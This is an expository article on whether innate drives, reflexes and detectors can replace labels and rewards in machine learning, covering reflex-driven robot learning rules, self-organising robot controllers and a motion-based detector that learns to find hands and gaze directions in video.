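# Instinct-Driven Learning: Can Innate Drives Replace Labels and Rewards?

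## What are instincts, drives, labels and rewards in a learning system?

Instinct-driven learning is guided by something the learner starts with, which may be a reflex, a detector for some simple pattern, a bodily need, or a built-in preference for novelty or control. Nobody supplies correct answers or scores while it learns. Young animals learn a great deal this way, and since the early 1990s researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence have tried to build machines that do the same.

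A learning machine is a program with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and it learns by changing them. Anything that determines how they change is a teaching signal. The main branches of machine learning differ mainly in where this signal comes from, which may be a person, the world or the machine itself.

### Three kinds of learning

In supervised learning a person attaches a correct answer, called a label, to each example. A photograph comes with the word "duck", and training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ until the system's answers match the labels as closely as possible:

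$$\min_\theta \sum_i L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ is its label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the system's answer, and $L$ measures the mismatch between the answer and the label. That mismatch is the teaching signal. In *Unsupervised learning*, Graves and Clancy (2019) compare this arrangement to a grandmother pointing out ducks to a toddler.

Unsupervised learning does without labels. In its self-supervised form, the one behind language models, training hides part of the data and has the system predict it from the rest. A language model predicts each word $x_t$ from the words before it, and training makes this sum small:

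$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The teaching signal is again an error, but the text itself contains the answer. People still chose the text and chose prediction as the training objective.

Reinforcement learning is about acting. An agent (a robot, an animal, a program that plays a game) senses its surroundings, picks an action, senses the result and receives a number, the reward. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy, usually written $\pi$. Learning changes the policy so as to raise the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

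$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent does better by reaching the reward sooner. The factor also sets how far ahead the agent plans. For a machine that acts ten times a second, $\gamma = 0.95$ gives a horizon of about two seconds.

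Many agents also learn a world model, which predicts what the agent will sense next given its actions. A world model contains no preferences. It can predict that driving forward will end at a wall, but something else must give the agent a reason to avoid the wall.

The formula for the return does not specify where $r_t$ comes from. The reward is external if a person or device outside the agent supplies it as a score on some task, and internal if the agent computes it by a built-in rule. In most engineering practice, the user writes the reward function with a particular behaviour in mind, which Murphy treats as a crucial part of the method.

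Labels and external rewards both take human effort to provide, and Graves and Clancy conclude that the trainers therefore limit what the system learns. Describing a photograph as a corgi catching a frisbee in a sunny park would teach a network more than the word "dog", but writing millions of such captions is laborious. Rewards can also be hard to reach. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player scores only after a long and exact sequence of moves. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019) point out in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* that an agent exploring more or less at random never reaches the points, so it has nothing to learn from. Designers can add smaller rewards along the way, but these can backfire. Murphy notes that a soccer-playing agent rewarded for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

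Aubret and colleagues classify learning by whether an expert gives feedback and whether the learner acts or only receives data. In reinforcement learning, the learner acts and gets feedback. In supervised and unsupervised learning, it only receives data, with feedback in the first case and without it in the second. They assign the fourth category, acting without expert feedback, to intrinsic motivation, of which curiosity is the familiar example. The scheme has no separate category for reflexes and innate detectors, though these can also guide a learner that gets no expert feedback.

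### Four forms of instinct

An instinct is anything that guides an agent's learning and is fixed before that learning starts. Evolution fixes an animal's instincts, and a designer or a designer's automated search fixes a machine's. This slow process is the outer loop, and learning within one lifetime is the inner loop. Some authors use the word "instinct" more narrowly. *Toward Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2021) applies it to innate behaviour, such as eye contact or following another person's gaze, whether a reflex, an emotion or a special-purpose structure produces it. The broader sense also includes things that produce no behaviour directly, such as a scoring rule.

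Our example is a small wheeled robot in an ordinary flat. It has two motors, a bumper, a ring of distance sensors, a camera and a battery gauge, and its charging dock is in the corner. Its policy is a neural network with random starting values, so the robot moves erratically at first. Nobody will label its camera images or score its driving.

A reflex is a fixed link from a sensor signal to a movement. For example, a robot might back up and turn whenever something presses its bumper. *Evolving Cognitive Architectures* (2026) gives such reflexes two functions, protecting the body and keeping its internal state constant, so a cut-out that stops an overheating motor would also count. The bumper reflex alone only helps the robot after it has hit something. But each collision also pairs a correct movement with the distance-sensor readings from just before the impact, and a learner can use these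 pairs to learn to turn before it collides.

An innate detector is a fixed mechanism that responds to one simple pattern in sensory input. The robot's might respond to two dark blobs above a third, which is roughly what a face looks like from across a room. It would miss faces in profile and sometimes respond to electrical sockets, but it would still roughly sort camera images into those worth examining further and the rest. If a fixed link also turns the camera towards whatever triggers the detector, the robot will collect far more pictures of people than one that looks around at random, and a separate learning process can learn from those pictures.

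A bodily need depends on an internal quantity that has to stay near a target value, and biologists call this regulation homeostasis. For the robot, the quantity is battery charge. Suppose the target is 80 per cent and a built-in rule gives a reward equal to the reduction in the gap to the target. Charging from 30 to 40 per cent then earns 10 points, and charging from 80 to 90 loses 10. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) defines reward this way for animals, building on an older psychological idea called drive-reduction theory, so food rewards a hungry animal and punishes an overfed one. Charging at the same dock can therefore be rewarding or punishing depending on the robot's battery level, even if nothing outside the robot has changed.

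A need can also change how an agent learns. In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026), a motivational signal combines low energy reserves with time pressure, and agents use it to adjust their learning and their decisions.

The last form is a built-in preference for novelty or control. To reward novelty, the robot could divide the floor into squares and give itself a reward of $1/N(s)$ on entering square $s$, where $N(s)$ is the number of times it has been there. The reward is 1 on the first visit and falls to 0.1 by the tenth. Aubret and colleagues describe this rule as efficient when there are few distinct situations and hard to apply when there are many. If the robot counted camera images instead of floor squares, hardly any image would recur exactly, so nearly every image would count as new.

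Control needs a different measure, which is how much the agent's choice of action determines what happens next. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives the example of a grid in which an agent can move in four directions. In the central cell, the four moves lead to four different places, so the choice carries 2 bits of information about where the agent will be. When the robot is under the sofa with its wheels jammed, all its commands lead to the same place, so its choice carries no information. A reward for control would teach the robot to avoid the sofa without being told that sofas are a problem.

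Innate drives, such as bodily needs and tastes for novelty or control, are instincts that make an agent seek or avoid certain conditions. A reflex alone does not make a robot seek anything, and neither does a detector until someone connects it to the robot's wheels or to a reward.

### Internal is not the same as intrinsic

The robot computes both its battery reward and its novelty reward on its own circuit board, but it charges in order to keep running, while it visits new squares for no further purpose. Both rewards are therefore internal, but only the novelty reward is intrinsic. People often confuse these terms. "Internal" and "external" describe where the signal is computed, while "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" describe what Aubret and colleagues call the "why of the action". A pupil who does mathematics homework because it is interesting has an intrinsic motive, while a classmate who does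 it for the grade has an extrinsic one.

They take the distinction between internal/external and intrinsic/extrinsic motivation from Oudeyer and Kaplan's *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, which gives a clearer example. A child who does homework to avoid being punished by his parents has an external, extrinsic motive. A child who does it because he believes it will get him his dream job has an internal motive, since nobody is pressing him, but the motive is still extrinsic because the homework is a means to something else. Only the child who does it for fun has a motive that is both internal and intrinsic.

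The robot gives a similar spread:

| Signal | Where it arises | Why the robot acts |
|---|---|---|
| The owner presses a button when the robot brings a cup | External | Extrinsic: to deliver the cup |
| A weight sensor on the robot registers that someone has taken the cup | Internal | Extrinsic: to deliver the cup |
| The battery rule pays for closing the gap to 80 per cent | Internal | Extrinsic: to stay charged |
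| The visit counter pays for unfamiliar squares | Internal | Intrinsic |

People disagree about the battery row because they define "intrinsic" differently. For Oudeyer and Kaplan, a motive is intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information, such as what the agent expected and what it got, regardless of what the information is about. The battery rule, which treats one sensor as an energy gauge and a low reading as bad, doesn't meet this definition, and they give the search for food or water as a typical non-intrinsic motive. For Belikov, a reward is intrinsic if the agent computes it only from what it observes in its lifetime, using no hidden facts about the environment. The battery rule easily meets that definition.

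*An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2023) says extrinsic motivation assumes an expert "or need" that supervises learning, which would make hunger extrinsic, but it also lists hunger and thirst among the stimuli that intrinsic motivation can draw on. The two statements are compatible if the hunger signal counts as one more source of information. A robot could find an unusual battery reading surprising, and investigate it, without any rule that a low reading is bad.

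Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, doubt that any sharp line exists and argue for a continuum. They may well be right about animals, but the stricter usage is still more useful for describing machines because it distinguishes hunger from curiosity. Both supply internal rewards, but only curiosity is intrinsic motivation, which is an internal reward for learning, novelty, skill or control that isn't tied to a task.

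Signals are also hard to classify by whether they come from inside or outside the agent. When the owner presses the button, a radio message reaches the robot, but a circuit on board must turn it into a number before the robot can learn from it. Aubret and colleagues describe a version of reinforcement learning that allows for this by splitting the learner's environment into an external part, here the room, and an internal part, which belongs to the agent and computes the signals from which the policy learns. Yoshida and colleagues add that the boundary between an agent and its environment is often hard to define. What matters for labels and rewards is whether anything outside the agent judges its performance. The owner does so by pressing the button, whereas the charging dock, which is also outside the robot, only supplies current.

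### A weak and a strong version of the question

Whether innate drives can replace labels and rewards depends on what "replace" means. In the weak sense, it only requires that no outside party supply labels or scores during learning. The agent may still score itself by any rule that was present at the start, even one written by an engineer.

Machines already meet this condition. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, trained a simulated fruit fly 20 times, each time with a different built-in drive. Different drives rewarded the fly for encountering what it could not yet predict, for varied experience, for influencing what happened next, or for acquiring distinct skills. In arenas with obstacles and sources of odour, the fly's policy chose ten times a second among seven movements, such as walking forward, turning hard left or grooming. It learned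 only from the internal reward. The researchers then stopped the learning and compared the results with recordings from real flies walking on a ball in the dark. A drive to acquire skills that an observer could tell apart gave the closest overall match in turning behaviour and in the brain activity that precedes a turn by 8 to 15 seconds.

The simulated fly did not learn to walk or groom from its drives. The researchers built those movements from recordings of real flies and fixed them in advance. They also measured how closely the simulated fly's wandering resembled a real fly's, rather than how well it performed a task. The experiment shows that learning without outside scores is possible, but not how much such learning can achieve.

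The strong version also rules out scores inside the agent. A score here is any number that rates how things are going and that learning pushes up or down. All 20 of the fly's drives fail this condition, as do the robot's battery rule and visit counter. Self-supervised prediction fails because training reduces an error. An innate detector also fails if a network learns by reducing the mismatch between its own output and the detector's. Taken literally, the strong version excludes nearly every large neural network in use.

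The question is still serious because animals may be an exception. Belikov observes that nature defines no reward function for living things. Evolution must have given them preferences some other way, and whether such a preference is a reward under another name is disputed. The simplest candidate for learning without a score is the bumper reflex. Suppose the bumper makes a robot back up and turn, and each time a fixed rule strengthens the connection to that movement from every distance sensor that was active just beforehand. After enough collisions, the sensors alone will trigger the turn. The robot has learned to avoid walls without computing a number for how well it was doing.

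## Can a reflex teach an agent without any reward signal?

In *Isotropic Sequence Order Learning* (Porr and Wörgötter, 2003), a real robot learned from its own collisions to avoid walls. It had a fixed reflex that pulled it back from whatever it hit, and a rule for changing its connections that used no reward. The rule, isotropic sequence order (ISO) learning, is called "isotropic" because it treats all inputs alike, including the one that triggers the reflex.

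A reflex always acts too late, as when a hand pulls away from a hot plate only after it has begun to hurt. But there is often an earlier warning, such as the heat felt before touching the plate. Like the robot in the flat with its bumper and distance sensors, an agent can learn to act on this warning, so that the reflex is no longer triggered. Daryanavard and Porr (2020), in *Closed-loop deep learning*, compare this to a driver who learns to look at the road ahead instead of steering at the last minute.

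### How the weights change

The learner has one input from the reflex sensor, numbered 0, and others from sensors that might give earlier warning. Each input passes through a filter that turns a short pulse into a wave that swells and dies away. Without this step the rule would have nothing to compare, because the warning may be over by the time the collision comes. The filter stretches the early signal so that the two overlap. The output $v$, which drives a motor, is a weighted sum of the filtered inputs $u$:

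$$v = \rho_0 u_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{N} \rho_k u_k$$

At the start $\rho_0$ is 1 and the other weights are 0, so only the reflex has any effect. Each weight then changes in proportion to its own filtered input times the rate of change of the output:

$$\frac{d\rho_j}{dt} = \mu\, u_j\, \frac{dv}{dt}$$

Here $\mu$ is the learning rate, a small constant. The rule builds on the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that a connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when both are active together. Hebbian learning multiplies the input by the output. Differential Hebbian learning, which includes ISO learning, multiplies the input by the output's rate of change instead, so the order of events matters. An input's weight grows if the input is active while the output rises, and shrinks if it is active while the output falls.

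For example, a robot with one distance sensor and one bumper might produce the filtered signals below in a collision. The rate of change at each step is half the difference between the next value and the previous one.

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance sensor, $u_1$ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bumper, $u_0$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rate of change of $u_0$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
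| Rate of change of $u_1$ | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the first collision the output is $u_0$. The product of $u_1$ and the rate of change of $u_0$, summed over all steps, is 2, so with $\mu = 0.005$ the distance sensor's weight rises from 0 to 0.01. The sum of $u_0$ times the rate of change of $u_1$ is −2, so the bumper's weight falls, but only by 0.01 times the distance sensor's weight, which is still close to zero. After ten such collisions the distance sensor's weight is about 0.1, and the bumper's has lost less than half a per cent. If the bumper signal had come first, the distance sensor's weight would have fallen.

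Now suppose the robot turns early enough to miss the wall. The bumper stays silent, and the output consists only of the distance sensor's own contribution. Its weight now changes in proportion to $u_1$ times the rate of change of $u_1$, which in the table is 1 at step 1, 0 at step 2 and −1 at step 3. The total is zero, so learning stops without anyone switching it off. The same holds for any signal that starts and ends at zero, because

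$$\int u\,\frac{du}{dt}\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[u^2\big] = 0$$

This calculation treats the weight as constant while the signal passes. If the weight changes noticeably in that time, the rise and the fall no longer cancel. In Porr and Wörgötter's simulations, the weight levelled off at a learning rate of 0.001 but kept growing at 0.01, even though the reflex was no longer active.

### The robot that stopped colliding

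The robot was a modified commercial model, 16 cm across, that drove at about 45 cm a second. Three collision sensors triggered its reflex. Two infrared range finders responded to obstacles within about 15 cm. That gives a third of a second's warning at full speed, but the time changes if the robot approaches at an angle. Each filter learns one delay best, so each range finder fed a bank of ten filters that together covered delays from about 50 to 500 milliseconds. All the signals went to two output units, one for speed and one for steering. The robot drove straight ahead when undisturbed.

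Porr and Wörgötter put the robot in an arena of 240 by 200 cm with three obstacles. At first it kept hitting things and got trapped. In the run they describe in detail, the last collision came after 85 seconds, and the robot steered smoothly from then on. By their account, learning took no more than 20 pairings of warning and collision. The weights kept drifting slightly afterwards, because the two range finders still fired one after the other and the rule learns from any such sequence. The behaviour resembles learning from punishment, as they acknowledge, but no part of the robot rated how well it was driving.

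In most runs, the robot ended up driving around and avoiding obstacles. In others, it stopped in front of an obstacle or rocked slightly back and forth. Porr and Wörgötter say this outcome looks trivial but is entirely compatible with the learning goal. They are right, because the reflex only distinguishes contact from no contact, and a stationary robot makes no contact. Learning can produce this outcome quite easily, since the speed unit adds the learned signal to a constant forward command, and the learned signal can cancel that command.

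A drive that only produces avoidance therefore rules out some behaviour but does not rank the rest. The robot explored its arena because its designers had given it a default speed, and it had no drive to restore that speed once learning had cancelled it. The robot in the flat would need something else to keep it moving, such as its battery rule or its visit counter.

### What the learner acquires, and a more stable rule

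The system learns a new movement rather than just triggering the old reflex sooner. *ISO Learning Approximates a Solution to the Inverse-Controller Problem* (Porr, von Ferber and Wörgötter, 2003) shows mathematically that the system learns the inverse controller of its own reflex. An inverse controller determines which movement will produce a desired result. Here the desired result is no signal from the reflex sensor, so the learned path uses the early warning to produce the movement that will cancel the disturbance before it arrives. In the arena, a gentle curve replaced the stereotyped jerk backwards.

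The drift at high learning rates was a more serious problem than it looked. In 2006 Porr and Wörgötter, in *Strongly improved stability and faster convergence of temporal sequence learning*, traced it to the fact that the output contains every input's own contribution. A larger weight makes a larger output, which can make the weight larger still. Their remedy was to take the output out of the rule and use the reflex signal instead:

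$$\frac{d\rho_j}{dt} = \mu\, u_j\, \frac{du_0}{dt}$$

Input correlation (ICO) learning changes each weight in proportion to the reflex signal's rate of change, so the weights stay the same at any learning rate when the reflex signal is constant. ICO learned up to 100 times faster than the earlier rule, isotropic sequence order (ISO) learning.

They compared the two rules on a simulated robot that had to find "food disks". This time the reflex was an attraction: when the robot touched the edge of a disk, it turned sharply towards the centre. The disks gave off a sound that the robot could use to aim from a distance. At the same fairly high learning rate, ICO learning settled after two contacts. ISO learning also found the right behaviour at first, but then its weights drifted until they changed sign, so the robot began to steer away from the food and never touched it again.

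A robot succeeds when it doesn't trigger its collision reflex, but not triggering an approach reflex is ambiguous, because the food sensor gives no signal both when the robot meets a disk head-on and when it goes nowhere near one. The ISO robot had unlearned its skill, and the event that could have corrected it no longer occurred.

ICO learning also worked on hardware. A robot with a camera used the bottom line of the image for its reflex and the top line as the early signal. After about ten contacts with a white disk it visibly turned towards disks from about 50 cm away, and after about 15 it reached roughly 90 per cent of those in view. A motorised arm learned to hold its position against pushes from a second arm in about four trials. In a water tank held at 70 °C, the controller learned in a single trial to counter the overshoot from a burst of heat, but it took much longer to learn to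 counter the dip in temperature that followed. Under the older rule, the weights still drifted in the best of 20 attempts at temperature control, even with a learning rate more than 1,000 times smaller.

The newer rule is no longer isotropic, so the designer must decide in advance which input is the reflex. Under ISO learning, any input can take that role, so a response learned from one signal could in turn be used to train a response to an even earlier one.

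### Deeper networks

In all these robots, a single layer of weights linked the filtered sensors to the motors, which is too simple to handle a complicated camera image. Daryanavard and Porr used the reflex to train a network with many layers. Their robot follows a line on the floor. Light sensors underneath measure how far it has strayed, and the reflex steers it back. The same error trains the network, which receives a view of the path ahead and learns to steer before the robot strays. In a simulated example, the typical size of the error fell from 0.05 with the reflex alone to 0.01 with learning. On a real robot, a network with 11 hidden layers greatly reduced the error within the first 1,500 steps.

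Two later versions changed how the error travels through the network. The usual method, back-propagation, passes an exact error value from each layer to the one before it, and these values can shrink to almost nothing or grow very large. In *Sign and relevance learning* (2021), Daryanavard and Porr send only the sign of the error through the layers, which determines whether each connection strengthens or weakens, while a separate signal sets how much. Their variant in *Prime and Modulate Learning* (2023) makes the changes larger when the robot's steering is getting worse. In one pair of trials with ten hidden layers, the robot learned the task in 23.1 seconds with this variant, compared with 266.3 seconds with ordinary back-propagation, and the advantage held across five learning rates.

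These networks learn by reducing the square of the reflex error, which is an internal score, so they satisfy the weak version of the question but not the strong one. ISO learning comes closer to the strong version because its weights change according to the order of events, and the rule isn't designed to minimize any quantity. Daryanavard and Porr attribute the networks' speed to an error signal that is available at every moment, but concede that learning from simple reflexes allows "no sophisticated planning".

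### Reflexes for approach and avoidance together

Paul Verschure, Ben Kröse and Rolf Pfeifer had built a similar learner in the early 1990s, which they called distributed adaptive control. *Distributed Adaptive Control* (Verschure, 1998) describes a robot with two reflexes. It turns away when it collides with something and approaches when a sensor detects a target. If neither reflex fires, it drives forward. Each reflex also activates a group of units representing an internal state, aversive for collisions and appetitive for targets. Fixed connections between the groups resolve conflicts.

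Hebbian learning, with an added term that weakens connections, links the range finder to these states. If a pattern of distances tends to accompany collisions, its connections to the aversive state strengthen until the pattern alone makes the robot turn away. Simulated robots that learned this way began to follow walls and find their way out of dead ends, though nobody had programmed either behaviour and the robots could not represent a sequence of actions. They only approached or avoided whatever they sensed at that moment, and both behaviours arose from how these responses interacted with the shape of the surroundings.

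Verschure and colleagues, in *Environmentally mediated synergy between perception and behaviour in mobile robots* (2003), found that what a robot learns also affects what it senses next. Learned behaviour biases the robot's sensory input, which shapes its perception to match the behaviour and stabilises both. For example, a robot that follows walls mostly senses walls, so it learns mostly about them.

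The earliest associations often dominated later ones, and a robot that had learned to follow walls might end up circling an obstacle. Verschure reports that a second version largely fixed this by having the internal state predict the range-finder pattern and learning only from the mismatch. A third version added a memory for sequences. Over 10,000 time steps in a simulated arena with four targets, the second version found 34 targets and had 106 collisions, while the third found 53 targets and had 73 collisions. But the third version stored a sequence permanently only after a rewarding event such as reaching a target, so it relied on something much like a reward to remember whole routes.

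### Behaviour with no target state

A reflex always serves to maintain some condition, such as an untouched bumper or a robot centred on its line. The physicist Ralf Der wanted behaviour to organise itself without any such condition. *Generation of Diverse and Functional Robot Designs using Superquadrics Parametrisation and Quality-Diversity* (Le Goff, Smith and Hart, 2026) explains his first approach, homeokinesis, which balances sensitivity and predictability. Sensitivity is how strongly the robot's actions change what it senses, and predictability is how well an internal model forecasts the result. Maximising only sensitivity would make a robot move chaotically, while maximising only predictability would keep it still. Balancing the two produces coherent exploration. A wheeled robot drives in lines or circles or spins on the spot, and it leaves corners because its actions have little effect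 there.

Homeokinesis has no target state, but it does have quantities to maximise. Der and Martius (2015), in *A novel plasticity rule can explain the development of sensorimotor intelligence*, dispensed with those as well. Their controller is a single layer of connections from joint sensors to joint motors. Ordinary Hebbian learning fails here because the robot settles into a fixed pose. Differential Hebbian learning does better, but once the motors stop, their rate of change is zero and nothing can start them again. The new rule, differential extrinsic plasticity, replaces the motor's actual rate of change with an estimate based on the body's movement:

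$$\tau\, \frac{dC_{ij}}{dt} = \tilde{\dot y}_i\, \dot x_j - C_{ij}$$

$C_{ij}$ is the connection from sensor $j$ to motor $i$, and $\dot x_j$ is how fast the sensor reading is changing. A simple internal model infers $\tilde{\dot y}_i$, the change in motor command that would explain how the joints have just moved. The last term makes old connections fade at a pace set by $\tau$. If something pushes a resting robot, the inferred change is no longer zero, so the push can start the learning.

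All the experiments were simulations. A humanoid with 18 motors, dropped onto the floor, went through a long series of movements and ended up crawling forwards. When seated with its hands on the cranks of a heavy wheel, it began to turn the wheel, although its only information about the wheel came from the forces on its joints. Two humanoids at the same wheel synchronized their movements. These behaviours appeared within minutes. Random search would have been hopeless because, with five settings per motor and 50 commands a second, there are $5^{900}$ possible command sequences for a single second of movement.

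The same kind of rule works on very different bodies. Der (2015), in *In Search for the Neural Mechanisms of Individual Development*, applied it to a simulated ball with movable weights inside, which learned to roll, and to a snake, which crawled or rolled sideways. The snake had no contact sensor, but it reversed when it hit a wall because the wall slowed its joints and the rule works on joint speeds. When Der switched off gravity, the snake lost contact with the ground and its coordinated movement quickly broke down.

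The humanoid has no goal of turning the wheel or swaying its hips, although these movements look purposeful to an observer. Der and Martius also gave their robots more help than the phrase "without specifying any purpose or goal" suggests. They chose the strength of the feedback and the time scale. Their six-legged robot mostly swayed or jumped on the spot until they wrote a few relations between its legs into the internal model. Then it walked, with several gaits like those of insects. They could also save the connections that produced a gait and replay them later, so the behaviours are usable, but a person chose which to keep.

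### How far the approach has scaled

Later systems have used Der's rules as components and selected among behaviours with a score. *DEP-RL* (2022) uses differential extrinsic plasticity to generate exploratory movements for muscle-driven bodies, and reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward to select which ones to keep. This division is sensible because small disturbances can easily change which behaviour the rule settles into.

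In the 2026 experiments by Le Goff and colleagues, an outer loop evolves robot bodies, and a homeokinetic controller gets each new body moving within a single trial, whatever its arrangement of wheels and limbs. The outer loop then scores the body by how many of 256 floor tiles it visited, but the controller never receives that score. An earlier version of the method tested 10,000 designs in 40 hours on 64 processors, whereas a comparable project that trained its controllers by deep reinforcement learning needed 1,152 processors for 4,000 designs. Testing whether a body can move therefore takes relatively little computation with homeokinesis, though other methods must still teach the robot a task.

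Reflex-taught learners have gone from using two range finders to using camera images, but nearly all their tasks still involve steering or holding something steady. The closest recent extension replaces the reflex with a richer instinct. Desert ants use their steps and a compass to keep a running estimate of the way home, a process called path integration. Its errors build up, so before young ants start to forage, they make short learning walks around the nest to memorise the view. Misiek, Philippides and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Control of Ant Learning Walks in a Mobile Robot*, built both abilities into a four-wheeled robot and tested it on a lawn at the University of Sussex. Path integration estimated the direction of home, and this estimate trained a second system to find that direction from panoramic images. The disagreement between the two estimates also controlled the robot's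 movements. When it was large, the robot moved slowly, turned often to look around and went home early.

Six learners started from scratch and made 44 walks in total. On the first walk the two estimates differed by 86.5 degrees on average, about what random guessing would give. From the fifth walk on, they differed by 35.7 degrees. Over the same period the farthest distance from the nest rose from about 4 to 15 metres. After each walk the researchers carried the robot to a point 12 metres from the nest and made it search by vision alone, and its searches centred more closely on the nest as it gained experience. People still had to put the robot back at the nest and reset its path integration before every walk. When the researchers moved three white cylinders 4 metres to the north-west, an experienced robot shifted its search in the same direction, which shows that it was using visual memory.

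## Can an innate detector replace labels in learning to see?

A reflex can correct a robot's movement, but it doesn't help the robot recognize what is in its camera image. People usually provide that information by labeling images. An innate detector could replace the labels if it picked out enough good examples for a learner to generalize from.

Hands are a hard test case because they change shape constantly and are rarely the most striking thing in view. They still matter to a baby, since they bring food and toys. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012), in *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, found that the general object-detection methods of the time did not learn about hands on their own, even from large amounts of data. Gaze direction is harder still, because it is not an object in the image and the cues from the head and eyes are subtle. Yet babies start to follow other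 people's gaze at three to six months.

One regular feature of hands is that they move things. According to *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning*, head cameras worn by infants show faces for more than 15 minutes of every hour before the age of three months, but for only about 6 minutes by the first birthday. By then other people's hands are in view instead, and over 85 per cent of the images with hands show them handling an object.

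### Finding hands from motion

The model that Ullman and colleagues built starts with a detector for "mover" events. In a mover event, a moving part of the image reaches a stationary part and makes it move or change. The detector divides each video frame into cells of 30 by 30 pixels and registers an event when a cell goes through this sequence:

1. The cell is stable for at least two seconds.
2. Motion flows into the cell and out again within one second.
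3. The cell is stable for another two seconds.
4. It now looks different from before.

Suppose a hand reaches in and takes a cup from a table. The cell that showed the cup now shows bare wood, so the detector registers a mover event. A ball that rolls across the table doesn't trigger the detector, because each cell looks the same after the ball passes as it did before. But a ball that knocks the cup away could trigger it, because the detector contains no description of a hand.

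To measure motion, the program estimates how the pattern of pixels shifts from one frame to the next. To check stability, it compares the cell's current pixels $A_t$ with a running average:

$$\bar A_t = 0.3\,A_t + 0.7\,\bar A_{t-1}$$

The program compares each cell before and after, using differences between neighbouring pixels rather than overall brightness, so a change in the lighting doesn't count. If the before and after versions differ by more than a threshold, the cell counts as changing. The program doesn't need to outline or recognise objects.

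The researchers used 30 black-and-white videos, about 65 minutes in all, of people walking, gesturing and moving objects on a table, along with some objects that moved by themselves, such as rolling balls. They scaled the videos so that a hand was about 40 pixels wide, roughly the detail a baby of three to six months can see from up to two metres away. They then took 2,500 image regions chosen by each of five cues and counted how many contained a hand:

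| Cue | Regions with a hand |
|---|---|
| Mover events | 64.7% |
| Any motion | 16.8% |
| Features typical of images of people | 1.8% |
| Visual salience | 0.5% |
| General likelihood of containing an object | 0.2% |

Half of the regions that plain motion selected came from a video in which people only walked back and forth. The mover detector found no events in that video, and this selectivity is its main advantage over plain motion.

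### From rough examples to a hand classifier

The program then treats the mover regions as if someone had labelled them "hand". It cuts out a patch around each event and follows it for two seconds. It trains a standard classifier with 2,500 of these patches as positive examples and 2,500 patches from the surrounding areas as negative ones.

About a third of the mover regions contained no hand, but 97 per cent of the regions the classifier reported as hands were correct (its precision). It found only 2 per cent of all hands (its recall). Its training examples mostly showed hands grasping things, so it missed hands in other positions.

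Babies also see their own hands, which could serve as examples. Ullman and colleagues tested this with video from cameras near two adults' heads. A classifier trained on these images reached only about 15 per cent precision on other people's freely moving hands, at the same 2 per cent recall.

Precision matters more than recall at this stage because the program later learns from its own output, so early mistakes would become training examples. In the first round, it keeps only the top-scoring 2 per cent of detections and tracks each one for up to two seconds. A hand that opens or turns in that time provides examples of new shapes. The program also trains a second classifier, which finds hands by following a chain of features from the face through other parts of the body.

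Each classifier then provides training examples for the other. If a hand has a familiar shape but the arm is in a new position, the appearance classifier finds the hand and the context classifier learns the position. If the arm position is familiar but the hand shape is new, the context classifier finds the hand and the appearance classifier learns the shape. The second round uses the top 10 per cent of detections, and the third uses the top 20 per cent. After three rounds, the system performed almost as well as the same classifiers trained on videos in which people had marked the hands. Each test used a video left out of training, but the eight videos showed only four actors, so some tests used actors who also appeared in the training videos.

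### Learning where someone is looking

People tend to look at an object just before and as they touch it, so a mover event also indicates where someone is probably looking. When an event begins, the program finds the actor's face and draws a line from its centre to the cell where the event occurred. It stores the direction of this line with a description of the face. For a new face, it finds the ten most similar stored faces and averages their directions $g_k$, giving more weight $w_k$ to closer matches:

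$$\hat g = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k\, g_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k}$$

Eight actors each moved objects around a table about 50 times, with no instructions about where to look. The system learned from seven actors and was tested on the eighth. Its accuracy approached that of two adults who judged the same face images.

The test used 807 of the 887 images of people making contact with an object. The researchers dropped an image if the face detector failed or if both adults were wrong by more than 30 degrees. Dropping images that both adults misjudged is reasonable because the actor may have been looking elsewhere, but it also removes some of the hardest cases. The system estimates direction only within the flat image, so it cannot distinguish a near object from a far one on the same line.

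### How much supervision remained?

Ullman and colleagues describe the learning as "completely unsupervised". The system learned without labels for hands or gaze directions, and the researchers used human markings only for testing and comparison. But besides the mover detector, the designers built in a face detector, the ability to track a moving patch, and the assumption that a hand connects to a face through other body parts.

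The face detector is the most important of these, because both the context classifier and the gaze learner depend on it. It came from existing software, and such detectors normally learn from faces that people have labelled. The experiment therefore shows that mover events can replace labels for hands and gaze in a system that can already find faces. The camera was also stationary. A baby's head moves, which shifts the whole image, so no cell would stay stable for two seconds. A head-mounted version would first have to cancel out its own motion.

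The mover detector is built into the model, but the researchers leave open whether babies are born with one, calling it "innate or early-learned". The closest evidence from newborns is about launching, in which one object hits another and sets it moving. In *The cradle of causal reasoning*, Vallortigara (2013) reports that newborns prefer a launch to a version with a delay at contact and to one with the two movements in the wrong order, and calls the mechanism "possibly innate".

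Even a preference present at birth may come from experience. Newborns prefer an object that speeds up and then slows down, as a reaching hand does, to one that moves at a constant speed. In *Born Knowing*, Vallortigara concedes that they may have learned this pattern from moving their own hands in the womb.

### The newborn preference for faces

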